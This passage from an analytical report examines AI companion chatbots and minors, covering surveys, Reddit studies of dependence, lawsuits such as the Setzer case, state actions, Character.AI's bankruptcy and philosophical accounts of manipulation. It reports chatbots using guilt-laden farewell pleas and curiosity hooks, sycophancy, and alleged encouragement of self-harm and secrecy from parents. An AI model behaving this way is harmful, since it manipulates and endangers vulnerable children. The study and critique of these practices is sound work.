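The scores suggest a milder reading, in which most children, including many with no particular troubles, chose the relational style and a few unusually settled ones preferred the transparent style. On the anxiety scale, where the average for children in general is 50, those who chose the relational style scored an ordinary 51.3, while the 35 or so who chose the transparent style were unusually calm, at 44.9. For family relationships, the scores were 46.6 and 51.9 respectively, so the relational group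 was a little below average. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it is also unclear whether anxious children are drawn to a chatbot that says it cares or whether earlier use of such chatbots affected how they feel. The second explanation is possible because 58% of the children had already tried a companion app.

The study is somewhat relevant to laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, but the transcripts differed in more than disclosure. The transparent chatbot also avoided speaking as "I", expressed no pride in the student and cited research. A chatbot could admit that it has no feelings and still be funny and warm, but these children never saw one that did both.

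### From adults to children

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned minors to chat with a companion over days or weeks. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with adolescents, but its chatbot is meant to treat addictions to games and social media. Anyone who applies the adult results to children therefore needs a reason to think the same process occurs in children.

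There is fairly good reason to expect the curiosity hook to work on children. It worked on adults after five minutes with an unfamiliar companion, and it seems to depend on curiosity and ordinary manners, which 11-year-olds also have. Children generally find it harder to stop than adults do, so the hook may well hold them longer, though nobody has measured by how much. De Freitas expects adolescents to be especially open to pleas for care because their sensitivity to other people develops earlier than their impulse control. This prediction is plausible, but the adult experiments have hardly tested the theory behind it.

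The finding on attachment also seems likely to apply to children. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, reports strong emotional ties to chatbots from early childhood through adolescence, with romantic ties appearing only in adolescence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) finds attachment and dependence among the themes of Reddit posts about teenagers and companions. Neither paper can show that a warmer chatbot causes more attachment in a 14-year-old, as Kirk's trial did for adults, but it would be surprising if the effect began only at 18.

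The effect sizes don't carry over to children, and neither does the finding that warmth made no difference to wellbeing. Most adults in these trials had already learned how to make friends, argue with them and make up. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes concerns, raised in an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, that chatbots could disturb this learning. A four-week trial with 40-year-olds could not detect such harm even if it were common, and it could also miss a benefit, such as greater confidence with friends.

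Researchers can hardly assign children to a chatbot they expect to cause dependence. But with parents' consent, a company could switch off farewell tactics for a random half of the minors who already use its app, and researchers could compare the two groups' sleep and loneliness a few months later. No child in the trial would get more pleas to stay than the app already sends.

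## Surveys and young users' own accounts

The best-known figure about minors and AI companions is that 72% of American teenagers have tried one. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), which reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media commissioned in April and May 2025. In the same survey, 52% used companions at least a few times a month, 13% used them daily, and 33% used them for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or role-play.

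### What the 72% includes

The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Such use included chatting about their day, so a boy who had once told ChatGPT about his football match could truthfully have answered yes. Some teenagers may also have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT, as Robb suggested to Education Week (2025), although Robb still thought that many children were using companions.

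Of all the teenagers surveyed, 18% used AI companions to practise conversation, 12% for emotional support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend and 8% for romance or flirting. More of them, 46%, regarded companions as a tool or program.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey with narrower questions, which covered 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of these, 64% said they used chatbots for any purpose, including homework, which is fewer than the 72% who said in a survey a few months earlier that they had tried a companion. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. But every companion is a chatbot, so the 72% must include some use that teenagers in the Pew survey did not think of as chatbot use, or did not count because it was in the past. In the Pew survey, 16% had used chatbots for casual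 conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Despite using different definitions, both surveys found that 12% of American teenagers turned to a chatbot for emotional support in 2025. That estimate is therefore much more reliable than the estimate that 72% had an AI companion.

### Younger children and other countries

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. It covers all kinds of AI, including search summaries and homework tools, and gives separate figures for the youngest children. Its figures on feelings are shares of children who use AI, which the table converts into shares of all children.

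| Survey | Ages | Any use | Emotional use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | 13–17 | 72% had tried a companion | 12% used one for emotional support |
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 13–17 | 64% used chatbots | 12% had got emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | 67% had used a chatbot | About 32% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI |
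| The same survey, youngest group | 9–12 | 58% had used a chatbot | About 23% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI |

Emotional use may have grown between autumn and spring, but it is unlikely to have nearly tripled. The 2026 question was broader, and more than a third of the children who said yes discussed feelings or problems with AI less than once a month. Only about 11% of all the children did so every week. Nearly a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds had done so at least once, though most companies set their minimum age at 13 or higher.

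Other figures for young children are much lower. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a March 2026 tip sheet for parents, cites research in which 20% of preteens and 9% of 8- and 9-year-olds used chatbots. That research may be older or have asked a stricter question, and it also counted chatbots in general. None of these surveys includes children under 8, so they don't show how many small children talk to AI toys.

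Ofcom, the British communications regulator, interviews a group of children on camera every year. The project's latest report, *Children's Media Lives* (2026), has a chapter on AI. The project follows 21 children, according to Ofcom's *Media habits (children)*. That is enough to show how one child's habits change but far too few to estimate a national percentage. A child might also be reluctant to discuss a romantic chatbot on camera with a regulator. The 2025 British survey in which ChatGPT was teenagers' favourite companion has the same definition problem as the American one.

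### Fun, comfort and practice

Robb and Mann asked the 758 teenagers who had used companions to choose up to three reasons for using them. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Eighteen percent wanted advice, 17% liked that a companion was always available, and 14% liked that it did not judge them. Fewer than one in ten said that using one made them feel less lonely.

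Of the users, 39% said they had used a social skill in real life that they had practised with a companion, most often starting a conversation. Girls reported this more often than boys (45% against 34%). The survey did not measure whether those conversations went any better, but a shy 13-year-old who tries out an opening line on a companion before saying it to a classmate is using the app sensibly.

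Common Sense Media wants to bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions, yet its own survey, by Robb and Mann, suggests that most teenagers use them lightly. Among users, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions. The often-quoted finding that 31% of teenagers find companions at least as satisfying to talk to as friends is less informative, because Robb and Mann asked the whole sample, including teenagers who had never used a companion.

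The 6% matter more for questions about dependence, but this sample has only about 45 of these teenagers, too few to study on their own. A third of all users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. They may have been avoiding their parents, or they may have had nobody suitable to ask.

The 2026 survey had similar results. In it, 56% of children said they would take their feelings or personal problems to a trusted adult first, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. Of those who had discussed such things with AI, a quarter sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Among children who used AI daily, 42% said it would be hard to go without it for a month, but that includes children who would mainly miss help with their homework.

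### Teenagers who wrote that they could not stop

In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) looked for the heavy users whom surveys mostly miss. They analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, written between January 2023 and April 2025 by people who indicated they were 13 to 17. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "obsess", "attach" and "quit", used a language model to pick out posts by teenagers, and removed irrelevant ones by hand. In a test on 100 posts, the model's classifications of which writers were teenagers matched a researcher's fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect).

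One researcher then coded all the posts and discussed difficult decisions with the team. To identify signs of dependence, the researcher used the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for increasing use, distress when use stops, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

Conflict was the most common theme. In 60 posts (19%), teenagers were frustrated that they could not cut down, and in 40 (13%) they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. Some had skipped classes or lost sleep, and one reported 89 hours of screen time in a single week. In 43 posts, teenagers described a strong attachment to a character.

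The other signs were rarer than the word "addiction" suggests. Only 15 posts described a relapse, and five described needing more time or deeper involvement to feel satisfied. In the category of distress without the app, the largest group was 22 posts by teenagers upset about updates. Some grieved for a deleted character, but others complained about stricter filters, as customers of any product might. Teenagers may also have had signs they didn't mention, since they weren't going through a checklist when they wrote their posts.

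When teenagers explained why they had started, they gave emotional reasons about four times as often as creative or recreational ones. Some said they could tell a character things they could tell nobody else, and some had created a father figure because they lacked a supportive parent. The survey showed nearly the reverse pattern, with entertainment first. The search terms probably explain much of the difference, since someone who writes stories with a chatbot for ten minutes a day has no reason to post about being addicted.

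The posts also describe creative play. One teenager was inspired to make fan art and start a comic based on the AI's story. Another had stopped drawing and writing because they now put all their ideas into the chat.

Some teenagers stopped or cut down on their own initiative. In 40 posts, they said they had realised the app was affecting their lives more than they had intended. In 18, they said they used it less once they had new friends, a relationship or other priorities, and in 17 they said they had lost interest because the filters made the characters dull. For the second group, at least, the companion seems to have been a substitute they no longer needed.

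### Stories, relationships and endless questions

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums up to April 2025. The study was not limited to minors. Three coders selected 334 entries in which people described their own addictive use, and sorted most into three types. Their agreement score was 0.78 after excluding people who were only discussing addiction in general.

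| Type | Entries | What users look for | Features linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Fictional worlds that they prefer to their own lives | Custom characters and plots, several chats at once |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | A friend, partner or free therapist | Constant agreement, claims of feelings |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Answers to one question after another | Instant replies |

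Shen and colleagues think all three types depend on the same attraction, which is that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. They compare this to having a genie. The types overlap, and the coders assigned each entry to the type that seemed dominant. But the size of the first group matters because most research on dependence has concentrated on relationships. A teenager can spend a whole evening on an adventure without believing that any of its characters loves her, and reminding her that they have no feelings would probably not make her stop.

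The coders found emotional manipulation through human-like design in 11 of the entries about relationships. One user objected to Character.AI's account-deletion message, which warned that people would lose "the love that we shared". The warning was fixed text in the app's menus rather than a character's reply.

What helped people stop seemed to depend on the type of use. Simply quitting or cutting down helped in 13 of 28 cases. Hobbies and other creative outlets, such as writing stories without AI, helped in 18 of 19 cases of escapist roleplay. Spending more time with real people helped all four users with a companion-type attachment who reported trying it, but none of the three who were absorbed in roleplay. The numbers are small and rest on users' own judgement, but they fit the idea that people stop more easily when something else meets the same need.

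Neither study can show how common dependence is. The Character.AI forum has more than 2.5 million members of all ages. Namvarpour and colleagues searched it for words that troubled users are likely to write, and their final sample was 318 posts from over two years. Teenagers who stop without difficulty rarely post about it, so the sample probably makes stopping look harder than it usually is. It may also miss some of the worst cases, because teenagers who do not think they have a problem will not ask strangers how to solve it.

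### Does loneliness come before or after?

The 2026 survey found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users also rated their happiness slightly lower than children who never used AI (7.9 against 8.5 out of 10). These figures have three possible explanations, which a single survey can't distinguish.

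Lonely children may simply be more likely to use AI. Suppose 440 of 1,000 children are lonely, roughly the overall share implied by the survey's figures. If 30% of the lonely children and 20% of the others use AI every day, 132 of the daily users will be lonely and 112 will not. Lonely children then make up 54% of daily users, as in the survey, even though AI has not changed how anyone feels in this example.

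The same percentage could arise if lonely and contented children started using AI at equal rates and daily use then made some of them lonelier, for example by replacing time with friends. Something else may also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. In the survey, children who had trouble concentrating on school assignments were more likely to use AI for schoolwork every week (56% compared with 45%). Struggling at school may make a child lonely and also lead them to use AI for homework, without the loneliness and the AI use affecting each other.

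Among children who used AI, 45% of lonely children discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of others. This fits well with the first explanation, that lonely children turn to AI, but children whom AI had made lonely might do the same. The experiment in which more anxious children preferred a chatbot that claimed to care does not settle the direction of cause either.

The Reddit posts include accounts of loneliness leading to use and of use leading to loneliness. One teenager started using a companion app after a breakup, and another stopped answering the friend who had introduced her to one. Both may well be right about their own lives. Loneliness could also lead to use, and use to more loneliness, in the same child, which would make it especially important to start any study early.

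### What a long-term study would need

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviews 100 studies of AI and young people from 2019 to 2026. None followed young people over time. Some examined companions. In one of these, children told a chatbot about secrets or sadness that they would not have shared with their parents. The review lists 52 protective measures. Researchers had evaluated only 13 of them. The proposals for companions include natural stopping points and encouragement to see other people, but nobody had tested these long enough to find out whether they reduce dependence.

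The review searched computing conferences, and 71 of its studies came from a single conference, so it could have missed work in psychology or medicine. Still, no long-term study of minors who use companions appears to have reported results. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its 2026 survey with different children each time, so the results will show trends but not whether any particular child became lonelier.

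A useful study would recruit children before they start using companions and question them every few months about loneliness, mood, sleep and time with friends. If children usually became lonely first and used companions more afterwards, that would suggest companions attract lonely children. If heavier use usually came first, that would be evidence that companions contribute to loneliness. The researchers would also need to record events such as a change of school or a breakup, which can cause both loneliness and heavier use.

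Researchers would also need logs from the phone or app, because few people can remember how long they chatted on a given day. Ofcom already measures which websites and apps British children aged 8 to 14 visit, and for how long. Such logs don't show whether a child was writing a story, looking for comfort or doing homework, so researchers would have to ask. They would also have to keep following children who stop using the app, or their findings would cover only those who stayed.

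The main practical difficulty is sample size. If about 4% of teenagers spend more time with AI companions than with friends, as Robb and Mann's figures imply, a study would have to recruit around 12,000 teenagers to include 500 who do. Recruiting through the apps would be cheaper, but it would miss the period before the children started using them.

Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors in November 2025 gave researchers a chance to study how companion chatbots affect teenagers. The company removed it for all minors, whether they were lonely or content, so researchers who already had data on their sleep and friendships could have compared the months before and after. But many teenagers may have moved to another app or given a false age, and the distress of suddenly losing a companion could have hidden any benefit of the removal for the first few weeks.

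## Deaths, lawsuits and company records

Surveys miss the worst outcomes because they can't include children who have died. Lawsuits often start from those outcomes, and they can force a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages that researchers never see. But most of what the public learns comes from complaints, in which one side sets out what it hopes to prove. No court appears to have weighed evidence from both sides and made findings of fact yet in a case about a minor who died after talking to an AI companion.

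### The case of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Google, and the app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who studied farewell tactics). Nearly all the claims about the app's part in his death are allegations.

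According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became closest to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that the character told him it loved him and had sexual conversations with him. Over the following months he became withdrawn, slept too little, left his school basketball team and spent his snack money on a subscription. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. As documents, the journal and chat logs are better evidence than a parent's later memory, but the public has seen only the passages that lawyers and reporters selected.

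In one of those passages, the character told him not to talk about hurting himself. Garcia alleges that in another it dismissed his doubts about suicide. In their last exchange the character asked him to "come home" as soon as possible, and he died shortly afterwards. Character.AI said in 2024 that he had rewritten some of the character's replies himself, including the most sexually explicit ones. The full logs should show which words came from the model, but the case never went to trial, where both sides could have argued over the logs.

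Companion apps often send users requests to come back, and adults posing as children in the audits received many of them. Most users would find such a request sweet or annoying, but a suicidal boy may have understood it quite differently. A model continuing a love story cannot reliably detect the difference.

Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from her legal team, the central question is whether the language model behind the characters is defective and foreseeably harms young people. The alleged defects included weak age checks and characters that presented themselves as real people. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Because the family sued over the app's design, their case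 did not rest entirely on what one character had said.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's two main arguments. The first was that courts have repeatedly dismissed claims that media companies' speech led a minor to suicide. The second was that users have their own right to receive the characters' speech. Because Garcia wanted an order changing how the chatbots worked, the company argued that her victory would take speech away from millions of other people.

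On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let the wrongful-death claim proceed but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

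Judge Conway's ruling was narrower than the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests. She was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's free-speech site, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive that output. At this point in a case, a judge also assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it had contributed to Sewell's death.

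Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where she complained about ideas expressed in it. That distinction is easy to apply to a daily reward or a missing age check, but much harder to apply to a curiosity hook. The hook is a sentence, but a reward model may have selected it because it gets replies. A court might treat the selection system as design and the sentence as speech, even though both are needed to keep the user in the app.

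FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by an American free-speech group, criticises Judge Conway's analysis as cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, and OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists four related suits that settled in principle at the same time. The terms are confidential, and the settlements are not an admission of wrongdoing. Other judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, and companies are now raising the same speech argument against state laws on AI companions.

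### One death, several possible causes

Even complete logs could not show what would have happened to Sewell without the app. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder in late 2023, some months after he started using it. The app may have made a healthy boy ill, but the timing fits equally well with an illness already developing that drew him to the app, which may then have made it worse.

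OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend itself. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Both claims could be true without establishing what caused his death.

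A jury can find a company liable even if its product wasn't the only cause of a death. It would typically decide whether the product was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the death and whether the company should have foreseen the danger. A verdict against the company would concern one child, so it would provide little evidence about the risk to other children.

Counting the lawsuits doesn't measure that risk either. In recent years, roughly six in 100,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 have died by suicide annually. At that rate, if each of Character.AI's 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors belonged to a different teenager, about 126 of those teenagers would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect, and many would leave behind chats that look terrible afterwards. A handful of lawsuits is therefore compatible with the app causing some deaths, preventing some,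 or both.

A single well-documented case can still prove important facts. One authentic log of a sexual conversation with an account registered to a 14-year-old is enough to refute a claim that safeguards made such conversations impossible. A dated email can prove that the company had been told about the problem by then.

### What the companies knew

In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they designed characters to entice children and put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing. It relies partly on public statements to show that the founders knew the dangers. According to the complaint, both men had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google held back from the public over safety concerns. In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worry about products that "can say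 anything", and that he had wanted to launch "as fast as we can".

Those remarks show that Shazeer cared about speed and knew the output was unpredictable. He didn't mention children or long sessions, so the remarks are weak evidence that he accepted a known danger to minors to increase use.

Kentucky filed an unredacted version in October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes transcripts in which characters encouraged self-harm, and a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre. The user complained that a character had become aggressive, mocked their mental illness and urged them to kill themselves. The email is more useful than the transcripts because it is evidence that the company received a warning eight months before it withdrew open-ended chat from minors. It doesn't show who read it, what they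 did about it, or how many similar emails arrived.

The transcripts are harder to interpret because, as Horwitz notes, it is unclear how the chats came about. The filing also doesn't give every user's age, though it alleges that at least some were children. Character.AI has said that it prioritises its users' safety. Google denies any role in developing Character.AI's products.

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document is unusually strong evidence of what Meta permitted, but it doesn't show how often children had such conversations.

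Internal Meta messages, made public in January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico, come closest to showing a choice by the company. In 2024, Meta's child-safety staff warned about romantic chatbots and pressed the company to let parents turn the chatbots off. Employees wrote that the company's leaders had refused, and attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of selecting misleading extracts, and said Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

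If the messages are accurate, Meta rejected a safeguard for minors that its own experts had requested. It is less clear whether it did so for the sake of engagement. According to a summary of one meeting, Zuckerberg's reasons were user choice and avoiding censorship, and Meta's employees were reporting his views secondhand.

OpenAI made a different kind of choice when it released its flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. It gave users' short-term approval more weight than the testers' vague warning, which was about the model's manner and did not single out minors.

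### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints were identical, so the suits don't represent eight independent investigations. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

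The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. A state can usually win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. OpenAI has admitted to the sycophancy but attributes it to faulty training signals, and the states' claim about its motives remains an allegation. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

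OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and says that states should make rules for the whole industry. The timing also helps its case, because all the alleged incidents may date from before the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Even if it is safe, OpenAI would still have to answer for what it told parents about the old version.

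States have good reason to try this route. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The settlement followed a trial over social media addiction, so it is evidence of the states' bargaining power but little evidence about chatbots.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can ask companies for figures that rarely come out in lawsuits. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

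The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they create and approve characters. It also asked how they test for harm before and after release, what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Good answers would help show whether a company had measured the effect of longer use on minors and what it had changed as a result.

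The FTC published the questions but does not appear to have published a report on the answers by early December 2026. A report may take years, since the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024.

### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

On October 29, 2025, while Garcia's case was still open, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It limited how long minors could chat until the ban took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The ban does not prove that the company thought its product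 had killed anyone. American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as evidence of earlier fault, partly because companies would otherwise hesitate to make such improvements.

Kentucky objects that children can still get in by giving a false birth date. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of 40 attorneys general is concerned that a new owner could reverse the limits because Character.AI adopted them voluntarily.

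Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company's own filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without the legal costs. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the founders returned to Google in 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal, weeks before Garcia sued.

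Bankruptcy normally pauses private claims for damages against the company, and families with unsettled cases may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws.

### Who gets the chats?

The company's most sensitive asset is its users' conversations. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the planned sale. The data covers more than 21 million American accounts and includes chat histories, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some users, including minors, had confided in characters posing as therapists. The attorneys general also quote the privacy policy, in which the company told users that it did not sell personal information.

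Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the first bidder to emerge for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on November 13, the day before Character.AI selected its $10 million offer, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

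Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. A fund managed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, owns Smirks and Pangs, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Disney, which had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters, is paying $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8.

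In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says that user data, except for minors' accounts and data, moves with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories.

This exclusion addresses the states' most obvious objection, but it may leave a large gap. If it depends on the age recorded for an account, it won't cover a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. It also may not cover what a 19-year-old wrote at 14, and the attorneys general specifically object to selling chats that users wrote as minors.

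The company's statement also did not say what will happen to the minors' chats that do not go to the new owner. Deleting them would protect the children who wrote them but would also destroy some of the best evidence of how often characters pleaded with minors to stay and what the company could have known about it. A court could appoint independent researchers to count such replies before the company deletes the chats, without giving the new owner access to them.

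## When designed engagement becomes manipulation

Eight American states accuse OpenAI of trying to manipulate ChatGPT's users, and De Freitas and colleagues say many AI companions respond manipulatively when users say goodbye. Philosophers disagree about what "manipulation" means, so the same reply can be manipulative by one definition but not by another.

Most definitions of manipulation first distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Dressing up for a date, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is also neither persuasion nor coercion, so a good definition has to explain why it isn't manipulation.

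Four practices of companion apps show how the definitions differ. One is a notification that begins with the child's name. Another is the plea "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The other two are the curiosity hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and a daily reward for logging in.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet isn't a hidden influence, however much it frightens a smoker, because she can guess who put it there and why. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the picture there so that smokers would take up drinking instead.

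Susser and colleagues discuss a case very close to a companion's reply to a goodbye. When Uber's drivers tried to log off, the app asked whether they were sure and told them demand was high. Susser and colleagues judge that this was not manipulative, because drivers could see what the company wanted. They would consider it manipulative if the app secretly timed the messages for moments when a driver had bills to pay. They also discuss a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers as young as 14 felt "worthless", information that advertisers could have used to target them. They call such targeting manipulative "beyond any doubt", though Facebook denied engaging in it.

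By this definition, an openly advertised daily reward is persuasion, like overtime pay. A notification with the girl's name is also harmless, unless the software times it for evenings when she has sounded miserable.

The two farewell lines are harder to judge. Mira openly asks the girl to stay, so the request itself isn't hidden. But the girl may assume that someone who says "I need you" really does, and that someone who promises to tell her a secret already has one in mind. The model usually hasn't generated the secret when it makes the promise. If the girl relies on those assumptions, part of the influence is hidden from her.

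Guilt trips are the strongest counterexample to this account. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) cites an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Most people would call this manipulation even if she saw exactly what he was doing.

Susser and colleagues would reply that either she could not resist and the father coerced her, or she could resist and gave in for a bad reason. Neither description fits well, because he didn't take away her other options, and calling guilt a bad reason overlooks how hard he worked to produce it.

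### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that have ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move one of another person's levers away from the setting he thinks is ideal for her. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this view, which treats manipulation as trickery, the most influential account.

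Noggle's account of manipulation handles open tactics better than the hidden-influence account does. In one of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel knows what he wants, but he is still trying to get her to give his wishes more weight than he thinks they should have.

The plea "I need you!" works much like a sulk, in that it is meant to make the girl feel guilty about going to bed. Presumably nobody at the company believes Mira will suffer when the girl goes to sleep, so guilt would be out of place. The hook is meant to make a trivial or non-existent secret seem more important than sleep.

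A daily reward is a less clear case, because Noggle counts both temptation and conditioning as possible forms of manipulation. It would be manipulative if the designers wanted the girl to come back even though they thought she had better things to do, but not if they sincerely thought a short daily visit was good for her.

That exception for sincerity is the account's main weakness. The father in Barnhill's example believes his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her. Likewise, a product manager who sincerely believes lonely children are better off talking to Mira than sleeping isn't manipulating them. Noggle accepts this consequence and compares such people to someone who sincerely teaches that the earth is flat. That person is mistaken but isn't lying, and sincere influence can still be wrong for other reasons.

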